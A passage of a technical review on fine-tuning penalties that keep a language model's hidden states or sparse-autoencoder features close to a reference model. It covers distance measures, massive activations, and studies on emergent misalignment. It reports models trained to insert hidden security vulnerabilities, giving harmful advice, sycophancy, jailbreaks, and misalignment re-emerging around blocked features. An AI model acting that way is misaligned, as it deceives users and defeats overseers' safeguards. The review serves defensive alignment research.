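Mukhoti and colleagues found that anchoring earlier layers in addition to the last one helped, while Le and colleagues found that anchoring earlier layers instead of the last one hurt. The best choice may be to anchor the last layer together with some earlier ones, which would be consistent with both results, but neither team tested that combination in a reward model.

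The output layer may also explain part of the difference. ANCHOR's reward model applies the same output layer to every dataset. If the last hidden states shift on unseen data, the output layer will score them incorrectly, even if they still contain the right information. Anchoring the last layer prevents that. The linear probes in the LDIFS experiments are retrained on the last layer for each dataset, so they can compensate for a shift, rotation or stretch. They lose accuracy only if information disappears or becomes harder to separate, and protecting the earlier layers that produce it may then matter more.

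The robot-control model's output network takes input from the hidden states at every layer, not just the last. Drift at any layer can therefore directly affect the robot's movements, which is a reason to anchor every layer.

How the weights are trained also matters. Mukhoti and colleagues let every weight in the encoder change freely, so training could alter the early layers in many ways without affecting the last layer's output on satellite photographs. LoRA allows only low-rank changes to each weight matrix, which may make such hidden changes to the early layers less common and reduce the need for extra anchors. Neither team ran the same experiment with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

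The two tests also measured different kinds of preservation. The LDIFS experiments measured CLIP's existing ability to recognise objects unrelated to the new task. The reward models had to learn to score answers, so Le and colleagues measured how well this new skill carried over to other data. A penalty can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, it could preserve general features of language that help a reward model judge new answers, but still let unrelated knowledge fade.

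ANCHOR's result is probably a poor guide to which layer to anchor when training a language model with reinforcement learning. A reward model can learn new scores through its output layer, but a policy with a frozen unembedding matrix can change its next-token probabilities only by changing its last hidden states, so anchoring the last layer conflicts with learning much more directly in a policy. Anchoring middle layers avoids some of this conflict, but developers would probably still want a KL penalty to limit how much changes in the later layers affect the output.

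Zhao and colleagues argue for protecting the top layers. They suggest that new information overwrites old features mainly there, while the middle layers combine the two better. When they applied LoRA only to a block of middle layers in OLMo2 7B, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 37.5%, against 28% with LoRA at every layer. Training only the top or the bottom fifth of the layers did worse. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning and measured how well the model learned rather than how much it forgot, so the claim about overwriting is still a hypothesis.

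### Which layers protect which behaviours

Developers who fine-tune a language model usually want to protect particular behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests or admitting uncertainty. None of these experiments tested which layers to anchor to protect a given behaviour. Mukhoti and colleagues measured the recognition of broad classes of images, and they say it is an open question which features encode which concepts. Le and colleagues used linear probes that predict overall preferences, and they note that the probes can't separate refusals from other qualities such as length. The robot study measured task success.

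The closest test in a language model measured general knowledge. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) used a penalty that keeps a model's attention patterns, meaning how much each token draws on each earlier one, close to the original model's. The original model scored 37.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. After fine-tuning, the model scored 36.7% with the full penalty and 35.8% with the penalty on only the last four layers, a difference that could be chance.

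In the same experiment, a penalty that kept only the unembedding matrix close to its original weights did at least as well, scoring 37.5%. Several different constraints therefore preserved the same ability, so success with one set of layers doesn't show that the ability depends on those layers. The scores are also not far above the 25% expected from guessing, which makes differences between the constraints hard to detect.

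A more informative experiment would be to train the same model several times, with anchors in different parts of the network, and measure refusals, honesty and factual knowledge separately after each run. Researchers would need to adjust λ so that each version learned the new task equally well. Otherwise, a set of layers could seem protective only because its penalty was stronger. Runs with anchors at randomly chosen layers would show whether the exact choice matters.

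## Which distance to use, and on which features

LDIFS, ANCHOR and the robot-control penalty all square the differences between two hidden states and add or average them. So a change of 1 adds the same penalty in every dimension, no matter how much that dimension normally varies or how it affects the model. Other distances weight the changes differently, and some penalties apply only to a few chosen features instead of the whole vector.

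### Four ways to compare hidden states

Squared L2 distance, ‖h − h₀‖², is zero only if h and h₀ are identical. Cosine distance depends on the angle between the two vectors and not on their lengths:

1 − (h · h₀) ÷ (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖)

It runs from 0 for vectors that point the same way to 2 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Mahalanobis distance allows for how much the reference model's hidden states normally vary. If Σ is their covariance matrix over a large sample of text, the squared distance is

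(h − h₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − h₀)

Squared Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to changes in directions where hidden states vary a lot. It equals the squared L2 distance after whitening, which rescales both vectors so that every direction has a variance of 1. Standardisation is a simpler version that divides the change in each dimension by that dimension's standard deviation and leaves out correlations between dimensions.

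Suppose h₀ is (3, 4) and training moves it to (4, 3). Each number changes by 1, so the squared L2 distance is 2. The dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24 and both vectors have a length of 5, so the cosine is 24/25 and the cosine distance is 0.04. For the Mahalanobis distance, suppose the two dimensions vary independently with variances of 1 and 100. The table adds two other changes from the same starting point:

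| Trained hidden state | Squared L2 | Cosine distance | Squared Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 2 | 0.04 | 1.01 |
| (6, 8) | 25 | 0 | 9.16 |
| (3, 7) | 9 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Doubling the vector gives the largest L2 distance of the three changes but a cosine distance of zero. Changing only the second dimension gives a very small Mahalanobis distance because that dimension varies a lot.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Zhao and colleagues used to track drift across layers, compares sets of hidden states instead of single pairs. The calculation puts the reference model's hidden states for many tokens into the rows of a matrix X, puts the trained model's into Y, and subtracts each column's mean. Then

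CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is now the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA stays at 1 if training rotates all the hidden states together or multiplies them all by the same number. A penalty would use 1 − CKA.

In the earlier two-token model, whose logits are (h₁, −h₁), reversing the sign of every hidden state is a 180-degree rotation. It swaps the two tokens' probabilities but leaves CKA at 1. A CKA penalty at the last layer therefore doesn't limit KL when the unembedding matrix W is frozen. The penalty makes more sense at a middle layer, where training can adapt the later layers to the rotation.

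Cosine distance does limit KL in a model that divides its final hidden state by its root-mean-square size, as LLaMA models do. After this step both vectors have length √d, where d is the number of dimensions, and the squared distance between them is exactly 2d times the cosine distance. Substituting this into the earlier bound gives

KL(new ‖ old) ≤ ½ d ‖W‖² × cosine distance

with the normalisation's learned scaling factors included in W. Squared L2 distance on the unnormalised vectors also penalises changes in length that the normalisation is about to remove. At the last layer of such a model, cosine distance is arguably the better match to what affects the output.

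A hidden state's length matters in the middle of the network because each layer takes a normalised copy of the state as input but adds its output to the original. If training doubles the state's length, the later layers' outputs change its direction by roughly half as much. A cosine penalty at a middle layer would not discourage this increase in length.

### A few very large activations

A handful of numbers in a language model's hidden states are thousands of times larger than the rest. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, counted an activation as massive if its size was above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median of its hidden state. They found such activations in many models, including these:

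| Model | Largest | Second largest | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 0.3 |

In LLaMA2 7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations for a short sentence were massive. They were always in the same two dimensions, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared at layer 2 and stayed almost constant until layer 30 of 32. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) notes that in other models, such as Phi-2, they build up over many layers.

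Size alone doesn't make these activations dominate a squared L2 penalty, because an activation that stays the same in both models adds nothing. What matters is how far it moves. Suppose that training moves every ordinary activation in a 500-token text by 0.1 at one layer of LLaMA2 7B, which has 4,096 dimensions. Together these changes add about 20,000 to the squared distance. The largest massive activation would add the following:

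| Change in the largest activation | Added squared distance | Compared with all the others together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 690 | 3% |
| 5% | about 17,000 | 84% |
| 10% | about 69,000 | 336% |

A shift of 5% is not unusual, because the largest activation in LLaMA2 7B already varied from text to text with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of its average.

Sun and colleagues also found that massive activations in the chat versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral models had largely the same sizes and positions as before instruction tuning. The exception was Mixtral 8x7B, where the ones at line breaks disappeared. Losing a single activation of 1,000 would add a million to the squared distance, about 50 times as much as all the ordinary changes in the example combined.

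Newer models have massive activations too. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found them in six LLaMA, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and traced them to a single input dimension of one early feed-forward network. In LLaMA 3.2 1B, this input was 8.8 for the first token of a sample text and about 1 or less for the other tokens. When they fed the network random numbers, massive activations appeared if the largest number was in that dimension, but not if it was in the other dimensions they tried.

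For large inputs, the network's output grows with the square of the input's size. A 1% change in the input would therefore change the massive activation by about 2%, so a small drift in the first layers could become a large L2 distance in all the middle layers.

It is unclear whether the penalty should exclude massive activations. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero in LLaMA2 7B, average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69% to 37%, and the model could no longer predict ordinary text. But setting them to their average values, which removes the variation between texts, had no measurable effect. Large changes to these activations severely damage the model, but much of a squared L2 penalty can come from small changes, which seem harmless.

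Cosine distance has the opposite problem. Suppose one activation in a hidden state is 2,600 and the other 4,095 each have a magnitude of 0.5. If training reversed the sign of all 4,095, the cosine distance would be only 0.0003. At tokens like this, a cosine penalty constrains almost nothing except the massive activation.

CKA can fail in the same way. If one token's hidden state has a length of 3,000 and 499 others have lengths of 30 in directions perpendicular to it, CKA stays above 0.99 even if training scrambles those 499 hidden states. Massive activations shrink in the last few layers, where Zhao and colleagues saw CKA fall in supervised fine-tuning. If their calculation included such tokens, part of that fall could come from CKA becoming more sensitive to the other tokens in those layers.

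### Dimensions that dominate distance but not behaviour

A few dimensions can also dominate distances across ordinary tokens. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) compared the hidden states of pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles in four older models with 768 dimensions each. In GPT-2's final layer, three dimensions accounted for 97% of the average cosine similarity between two random tokens. In two layers of XLNet, one dimension accounted for more than 99%.

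L2 distance was no better. In GPT-2's ninth layer, it depended almost entirely on the three dimensions with the highest variance. After the researchers removed those dimensions, the distances between tokens accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in the original distances.

These dimensions often had little effect on the model's output. The researchers set individual dimensions to zero and measured the KL divergence between the output probabilities before and after. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity had almost no effect on the output. The mismatch was smaller in BERT, and dominant dimensions often affected the output somewhat more than ordinary ones.

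Sun and colleagues saw a collapse when they removed massive activations where they first appear, before most of the layers that rely on them. Timkey and van Schijndel intervened in the last four layers, where little computation remains, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Their results also come from comparing different tokens in one model, whereas a hidden-state penalty compares the same token in two models. A dimension that varies a lot between tokens may not change much during fine-tuning. The findings are a good reason to check which dimensions contribute most to a penalty, but they don't prove that a few will always dominate it.

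Standardisation was the most successful correction that Timkey and van Schijndel tried. It brought the similarity of words' hidden states closer to human judgements of how similar the words are, in nearly every layer of all four models. In a penalty it is simple to apply. Both models' hidden states have the same mean subtracted, so the mean cancels and only the division remains:

Σᵢ (hᵢ − h₀ᵢ)² ÷ σᵢ²

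where σᵢ is the standard deviation of dimension i in the reference model.

When massive activations are present, standardisation can under-penalise changes at ordinary tokens. If a dimension is close to zero at most tokens but reaches 2,600 at one token in 500, its standard deviation is about 116. A 1% shift in the massive activation then adds only 0.05 to the penalty, which solves the original problem. But an increase of 100 in that dimension at an ordinary token would add only about 0.7. This could matter, because Sun and colleagues found that most attention from later tokens goes to tokens with massive activations. Developers could avoid this by excluding those tokens from both the calculation of σᵢ and the penalty.

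Full Mahalanobis distance also corrects for correlated dimensions, but it requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix Σ. For 4,096 dimensions, Σ has almost 17 million entries, and the estimate can't be inverted if the sample contains fewer than about 4,000 tokens. Dividing by variance also magnifies changes in low-variance directions. Where the variance is 0.0001, a change of 0.1 adds 100 to the penalty.

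Some low-variance directions may be worth protecting. A feature that is active only when the model refuses a request hardly varies across ordinary text, so Mahalanobis distance would weight changes in it heavily. Other low-variance directions contain only noise, and the formula weights changes in those heavily too. Developers can add a small constant to every variance to limit this weighting, but that also reduces the extra protection for rare features.

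ANCHOR avoids most of the trouble with massive activations, perhaps unintentionally, because it leaves out prompt tokens, including the first token of the text, and by default anchors only the last layer. LDIFS for language models covers all tokens at several middle layers, where massive activations are at full size.

### Comparing sparse features instead of whole vectors

A sparse autoencoder allows a more selective comparison. Its encoder turns a hidden state h into a long list of feature activations, c = ReLU(Eh + b), where E is a trained matrix, b is a trained vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Most activations are zero, and a decoder approximately rebuilds h from the rest.

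Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced an exact KL penalty with a penalty on such features. Their method, feature-level constrained preference optimisation (FPO), builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. The pairs were fixed, and the model generated no text during training.

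For each answer, FPO averages every feature's activation over the tokens. It then takes the k strongest features in either model and computes the mean squared difference from the reference model:

D = (1/k) Σᵢ (c̄ᵢ − c̄₀ᵢ)²

The loss for a pair of answers is −log σ(u), where σ is the logistic function and

u = β[ℓ(preferred) − ℓ(rejected)] − γ − αβ[D(rejected) − D(preferred)]

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token, γ is the first term computed with the reference model, and α sets the strength of the feature penalty.

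The training code treats D(preferred) as a constant, so the penalty's gradient restrains features only on rejected answers and leaves them free to change on preferred ones. The gradient also contains a factor of 1 − σ(u), so the penalty weakens once the model clearly favours the preferred answer. An ordinary hidden-state penalty with a fixed λ is not limited to rejected answers and does not weaken in this way.

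Averaging over tokens loses some information. If a feature rises by 1 at one token and falls by 1 at another, D doesn't change. Yin and colleagues prove that smaller token-by-token feature differences at the last layer give a lower upper bound on KL, provided that the autoencoder rebuilds hidden states accurately and the logits change only slightly. The proof doesn't cover the averaged distance in the loss, which weakens the theoretical case for FPO.

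FPO's main advantage is that it uses fewer computing resources. With the Gemma models in the experiments, an exact KL penalty needs about 262 million probabilities for a 1,024-token text. FPO runs the reference model once before training and saves a short list of feature activations for each answer. Average GPU memory was 45.5 GB, compared with 53.5 GB for TDPO-2, a version of DPO with an exact KL penalty. This is a 15% reduction, though the paper reports 17.6% because it divides the difference by FPO's figure instead of TDPO-2's.

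Little of this saving would carry over to reinforcement learning, because the texts change at every step and the usual KL estimate already takes little compute.

Yin and colleagues trained Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare the answers. The table shows how often it preferred FPO's answers on the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length:

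| FPO compared with | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 54.7% | 51.2% |
| DPO | 51.7% | 51.0% |
| SimPO, which uses no reference model | 51.1% | 50.2% |
| TDPO-2, with exact KL | 50.9% | 50.2% |

With 805 questions, chance alone moves these figures by nearly 2 points, and FPO's leads over the other preference methods are no larger than that. The paper's headline gain of 5 points is over the supervised model, which had no preference training.

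The most direct test of features against output probabilities compared FPO with a version of SimPO that has a KL penalty. On the 2B model, FPO gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 64.1% of pairs, against 63.6% for SimPO with KL. The diversity of their answers was also almost the same, so features did about as well as output probabilities in this test, but no better.

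The choice of layer made more difference. Accuracy rose from 57.2% with features from layer 7 to 63.6% with features from layer 25, the model's last. Adding a second layer reduced it to between 58.2% and 62.1%, and using three layers reduced it to 51.4%, close to chance. This is compatible with the LDIFS result that using several depths gives more protection than using one, because Yin and colleagues measured how well the model learned new preferences, and adding layers without changing α probably made the penalty stronger.

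They also tried penalising only features related to a particular ability. With a penalty on French-related features, the share of answers in French fell from 80% to 3%, while German and Italian fell less. With a penalty on features related to harmful content, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 30% to 5%, but with a penalty on safety-related features, it rose to 80%.

The squared difference can explain the last result. It penalises movement in both directions, so it holds a feature at its level in the reference model. The reference model here had probably had little safety training, in which case the penalty would have stopped safety features from growing. Protecting a feature therefore helps only if the reference model already has it at the right level.

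### Blocking features in one direction only

To prevent emergent misalignment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, avoided this problem by penalising a feature only when it moves the wrong way. They used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA to train Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice. The model was supposed to learn to give such advice without becoming harmful on other subjects, which is an unusually hard test because the task and the side effect are so alike.

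To find the features to block, they first fine-tuned the model without any protection until it became misaligned. They then compared it with the original, using a sparse autoencoder with about 131,000 features at layer 20 of 32:

1. They ran both models on 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment, and kept the 250 features whose average activation had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
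2. They tested whether each feature could cause misalignment. They added its direction to the original model's hidden states to see whether harmful answers increased, and pushed the misaligned model the other way to see whether they decreased. About 80 features went through to the next step.
3. They varied the strength of the push for each remaining feature and recorded its largest effect with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The 20 best features formed the final set.

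Let K⁺ be the chosen features that rise with misalignment and K⁻ those that fall. If z is a feature's activation in the trained model and z₀ its activation in the reference model, the penalty at each answer token is

Σ over K⁺ of max(0, z − z₀)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(0, z₀ − z)²

Suppose a feature in K⁺ has an activation of 2 in the reference model. If training raises it to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25. If training lowers it to 1, the penalty is zero, whereas an ordinary squared difference would be 1.

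Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested the trained models on 29 other prompts, using two language models as judges. Without the penalty, 40% of answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. With λ at 1,000, misalignment fell to 21%, with almost no incoherent answers. With λ at 100,000, it fell to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were incoherent. When they also froze layers 21 to 32, which the penalty's gradient can't reach, misalignment fell from 38% to 3% and incoherence stayed close to its level in plain training.

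The same 20 features also worked for other kinds of data. The researchers fine-tuned separate models on six domains, including bad health, legal and career advice and insecure code. At λ = 13,000, misalignment fell by 93% on average relative to plain training. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models' success at the narrow task fell by about 4%. A set of 42 features reduced misalignment by 95 to 98%, though the paper's figures for this version are inconsistent.

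For a given reduction in misalignment, BLOCK-EM also preserved more performance on the narrow task than a KL penalty or three other defences did. One of the three changes the training prompts to request the bad behaviour openly. Another pushes hidden states towards the bad behaviour during training, so that the weights shift less in that direction. The third pushes hidden states away from the bad behaviour after training. The experiment didn't include a whole-vector penalty such as LDIFS, so it doesn't show that penalising selected features works better than anchoring the whole vector.

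Several checks suggest the choice of features matters. Blocking 20 random features did nothing, and blocking the 20 that had changed most, chosen without the causal tests, was only partly effective. Randomly swapping the directions in which the features were blocked weakened the effect a lot. Most of the benefit appeared once the set reached about 13 features, but the three features added just before that did little by themselves. Repeating the procedure at the last layer was much less effective, although the autoencoder there came from a different version of the model.

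### How misalignment returned with longer training

These results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually came back even with strong penalties. With λ at 3,000, about 32% of answers were misaligned after two passes. Yet the penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again.

The evidence best supports the explanation that misalignment returned because the model found other directions at layer 20 with a similar effect. The researchers also considered two other explanations. Training might have changed what the autoencoder's features meant, but the autoencoder still rebuilt the hidden states accurately. The layers after layer 20 might have learned to produce misalignment by themselves, but it returned even when those layers were frozen.

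This is not surprising, because the penalty constrains so little of the hidden state. With an encoder of the kind described above, 20 features depend on at most 20 directions, so the penalty leaves at least 4,076 of the 4,096 dimensions free. When the researchers repeated their search on the newly misaligned model, they found more features that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was about 60% of the first set's. Blocking 100 features from both searches kept misalignment consistently lower during longer training.

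One of their tests is directly relevant to whole-vector penalties. In the model where misalignment had returned, they replaced the layer-20 hidden state with the original model's at every generated token, leaving the fine-tuned weights in later layers unchanged. Misaligned answers fell to zero, none were incoherent, and 2% were refusals.

A very strong hidden-state penalty at layer 20 would come close to setting the whole hidden state back to its original value, so the test suggests that such a penalty could close the routes that BLOCK-EM leaves open. The penalty might also stop the model from learning the financial task, and the paper gives no score on that task for this test.

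### Choosing how much to restrain

Developers can penalise distance across the whole hidden-state vector without knowing which features matter. This can protect behaviour that nobody thought to test, as long as the anchored texts activate the relevant parts of the network, but it also resists useful changes. A penalty on chosen features leaves the model much freer to learn, but it protects only what developers have identified, and training can still change the same behaviour through other features.

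To choose features, BLOCK-EM needs a sparse autoencoder for the right model and layer, and a model that already shows the unwanted behaviour. Developers can often produce such a model for a known problem like emergent misalignment, but not for a failure they haven't anticipated. The transfer between six domains is encouraging, though all six used data designed to teach bad advice or insecure code.

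In reinforcement learning, developers could run the same search on a policy that had learned to exploit its reward. The resulting penalty might not remain effective, because reinforcement learning rewards any route to a high score. If misalignment emerged along new directions within two passes of supervised training, reward hacking could well do the same. Developers would probably have to repeat the search during training.

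An untested option lies between the two approaches. Developers could remove from h − h₀ the directions that the unembedding matrix reads most strongly, and penalise only what remains:

‖P(h − h₀)‖²

where P is a matrix that projects out those directions. The policy could then change its output freely as far as this term is concerned, and a separate KL penalty could limit the output. In the earlier example of a middle layer where a later layer used h₂ only for medical requests, W reads h₁. The projected penalty would let h₁ change and still push h₂ back.

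Deciding which directions to remove is difficult because almost every direction in a real model affects the logits to some extent, so developers have to choose a cut-off. In GPT-2 Small, only about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect, and a strict cut-off would leave very little to penalise. A looser cut-off would protect more directions but bring back some of the conflict with learning. The idea also seems better suited to middle layers than to the last one, where directions that W maps almost to zero can affect the output only through normalisation.

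The published results are a poor guide to which distance works best. LDIFS, ANCHOR and the robot-control penalty all use squared differences, but differ in tasks, layers, tokens and penalty coefficients. Yin and colleagues varied the layer and the penalty strength, but not the distance. The closest controlled comparisons are image-network experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Nielsen and colleagues, in which absolute and squared differences gave similar results.

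Neither experiment tested cosine, Mahalanobis or CKA penalties in a language model. A fair test would need a separately chosen λ for each distance, because cosine distance can't exceed 2 while squared L2 distance can reach thousands. Until someone runs one, a reasonable starting point is squared L2 distance with each dimension divided by its variance, leaving out the few tokens that have massive activations.

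## Whether the penalty protects alignment

The closest tests of whether a whole-vector penalty protects alignment are experiments on emergent misalignment. All of them used supervised fine-tuning, so they provide little direct evidence about reinforcement learning.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Tan and colleagues described the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o to put security vulnerabilities in code without telling the user, and it then gave misaligned answers to a wide range of questions unrelated to code. A model trained this way might suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

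Emergent misalignment was weak in small models at first. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes three new datasets that made it much stronger. Small models trained on them gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% before. The effect appeared in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including one with half a billion parameters, and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA.

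One possible cause is forgetting, in which the new training erodes what the model learned in earlier alignment training. Another is that the model already represents a malicious character learned from its original training text, and fine-tuning on harmful answers makes it adopt that character everywhere.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the second explanation. The researchers found a small set of directions in the hidden states associated with such a character. When they removed these directions on every forward pass during fine-tuning, broad misalignment didn't develop. Removing the same number of random directions left the misalignment rate at 27.5%, almost the same as with no removal. Adding the directions to the original model's hidden states produced broad misalignment without any fine-tuning.

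The random directions may have carried less of the hidden state's total size, which weakens the comparison. The chosen directions also overlap with those behind ordinary assistant behaviour, so removing them could have other effects. Still, the result suggests that emergent misalignment depends on identifiable changes in the hidden states. If so, a penalty that actually kept those states from changing should prevent it.

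### The LDIFS test

In work presented at ICML 2026, Kaczér and colleagues tested whether LDIFS protects alignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA separately on four flawed datasets. One contains insecure code, and the others contain subtly harmful answers to legal, medical and security questions. Each run made a single pass through 5,400 examples, and LDIFS compared hidden states at every fifth layer on those same examples.

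They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions on other subjects. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, so incoherent text didn't count. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

| Training data | No penalty | LDIFS | KL penalty | 5% safe data added |
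|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 3.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 26.8% | 2.2% | 2.3% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 20.2% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
| Security | 26.3% | 24.4% | 2.0% | 1.4% |

The rate was 0.08% before fine-tuning. It stayed between 0% and 1.3% after training on good answers from the same four domains, so the harmful answers caused the damage, not the change of subject.

LDIFS made no visible difference. The average over the four datasets was 18.8% with or without it. The KL penalty cut the average to 1.6% with the same harmful training examples. Mixing in ordinary helpful answers worked nearly as well, but on the security data it also raised the share of incoherent answers from 19% to 26%.

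The KL result also held for Qwen2.5 32B, where misalignment after training on the legal data fell from 40.8% to 5.8%. The researchers didn't test LDIFS on the larger model.

### Did the penalty take hold?

A null result like this could mean that keeping hidden states close doesn't prevent emergent misalignment, or that the penalty never kept them close. Kaczér and colleagues tried five penalty coefficients for each method and also asked the models questions from the training domain. The next table averages the results over the four datasets. "General" is the share of misaligned answers on other subjects, which should be low. "In-domain" is the share on the training subject, which shows how much the model learned to give the harmful answers it was trained on.

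| Coefficient | LDIFS, general | LDIFS, in-domain | KL, general | KL, in-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 19.5% | 36.0% | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 19.1% | 36.0% | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 19.9% | 36.0% | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 18.6% | 36.4% | 0.04% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 | 18.8% | 36.0% | 0.05% | 2.3% |

The KL columns look as expected for a working penalty. At 0.03, misalignment on other subjects is 43% lower, while in-domain learning is only 4% lower, so the benefit doesn't come only from learning less. At 0.1, the setting in the main results, the model learned only about half as much of the task, and at 0.3 it barely learned the task.

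The scores barely change between LDIFS settings, and the small differences are well within the noise. Each score comes from one training run, and the percentages imply roughly 2,400 answers per model, so sampling alone could move a score of 25% by about a point. The paper also gives the score for the KL penalty at 0.1 on the legal data as 2.2% in one place and 3.0% in another.

Here, a hundredfold increase in λ affected neither learning nor misalignment. A strong enough penalty should slow learning, so this suggests that the penalty was too weak at every value tested. Kaczér and colleagues noticed that λ hardly mattered and reported the results for 1.0 because it was the largest value they had tried.

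As printed, the formula would make the penalty enormous, so the code may take an average that the formula omits. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a similar loss, which matches a model's hidden states on two versions of a prompt. Although that loss is an average, the researchers still multiplied it by 0.0001 to prevent numerical overflow, because activations can reach 100 to 300 or more.

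But averaging may not fully explain the flat results. ANCHOR also uses an average, and its λ is 10,000 times smaller than the largest value here, yet it generally reduced drift in reward models. This may be because it penalises the last layer, where hidden states usually move much further. A coding mistake that compared the model with itself, or stopped the penalty's gradient from reaching the weights, would also produce flat results.

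It's also possible that the penalty did hold the anchored layers in place and the model learned everything in the last few layers, after the final anchor. This seems unlikely, because the scores would have to be the same whether learning was spread across the whole network at a small λ or confined to a few layers at a large one. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's layer-20 test also counts against it, since restoring the original hidden states removed the misalignment. However, the later layers in that model hadn't trained under this kind of penalty.

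Kaczér and colleagues' code is public, so anyone can check how it normalises the distance. Recording the hidden-state distance with and without the penalty would be more informative, because it would show directly whether LDIFS reduced drift. Researchers could then raise λ until in-domain learning began to fall.

For now, the result is good evidence that this version of LDIFS doesn't prevent emergent misalignment at the penalty strengths tested, but poor evidence that a model can become broadly misaligned while its hidden states stay close to the reference model's.

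The KL penalty's protection can be lost in later training. Kaczér and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a KL penalty also kept misalignment narrow, but the misalignment spread after a little further training without the penalty. The penalty had held the model in a state that the training data alone would not have produced, and a hidden-state penalty might well have the same weakness.

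### Penalising distance on aligned examples

In July 2025, Azarbal and colleagues compared a hidden-state penalty, applied to a separate set of well-behaved examples, with six other methods. Their medical experiment used Qwen3-8B to test whether harmful advice would spread beyond medicine.

They counted any answer that scored below 80 out of 100 for alignment as misaligned, because the original Qwen3-8B never scored below 80. This threshold is much stricter than the one Kaczér and colleagues used, so the misalignment rates in the two studies can't be compared directly.

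Every method traded some learning for some alignment. The KL penalty and direct preference optimisation gave the best combinations of the two, and the hidden-state penalty did worse than either. Results varied little between training runs in this experiment, so the ranking is probably not due to chance.

Simply adding the aligned examples to the training data didn't help, and slightly reduced alignment on other subjects. The examples came from a preference dataset, and the researchers later explained that some of the preferred answers weren't very good, only better than the rejected ones. Training on such answers teaches the model to copy them. A penalty on the same text instead keeps the model's predictions or hidden states close to the reference model's, so mediocre examples can still be useful. This is an advantage of both kinds of penalty, because developers rarely have many excellent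 answers.

The hidden-state penalty looked better in the sycophancy experiment with the small Gemma model, where both it and the KL penalty looked promising. An answer counted as sycophantic if the model agreed with a false claim even though it gave the right answer when asked plainly. A third method, gradient projection, gave the best trade-off. It removes from each update the part that points along the gradient for the aligned examples.

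The 95% confidence intervals over six training runs were wide for every method, including training with no protection. The experiment is some evidence that a hidden-state penalty can reduce sycophancy, but it doesn't show whether the penalty does so better or worse than KL.

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could matter:

| | Kaczér and colleagues | Azarbal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
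| Text for the penalty | the harmful training data | a small set of aligned examples |
| Anchored layers | every fifth | every hidden layer |
| Distance | sum of squares, as printed | mean squared error, averaged over layers |
| Strength | λ from 0.01 to 1.0 | several strengths, plotted as a curve |
| Models | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3-8B and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma |
| Hidden-state penalty | no effect | behind KL on medical advice, promising on sycophancy |
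| KL penalty | large reduction | among the best on medical advice, promising on sycophancy |

The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference made the hidden-state penalty work better in the second. The KL penalty did well in both, whether the text was harmful or aligned, so harmful text doesn't make every penalty useless, though it may still be a particular problem for the hidden-state penalty.

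Suppose one direction at a middle layer represents a malicious speaker. In the reference model, the activation along this direction is 0 on helpful text and 3 on harmful text. The fine-tuned model then learns to behave as a malicious speaker from the start, so its activation is 3 on all text.

On the harmful training answers, the reference model's value is already 3 because the text itself is harmful. The fine-tuned model's value is also 3, so the squared distance is zero. In these examples, the penalty is nonzero only on the prompt, before the harmful answer begins. On an aligned example, the reference model's value is 0 throughout, so the squared distance is 9 at every token and the penalty pushes the fine-tuned model's value back down.

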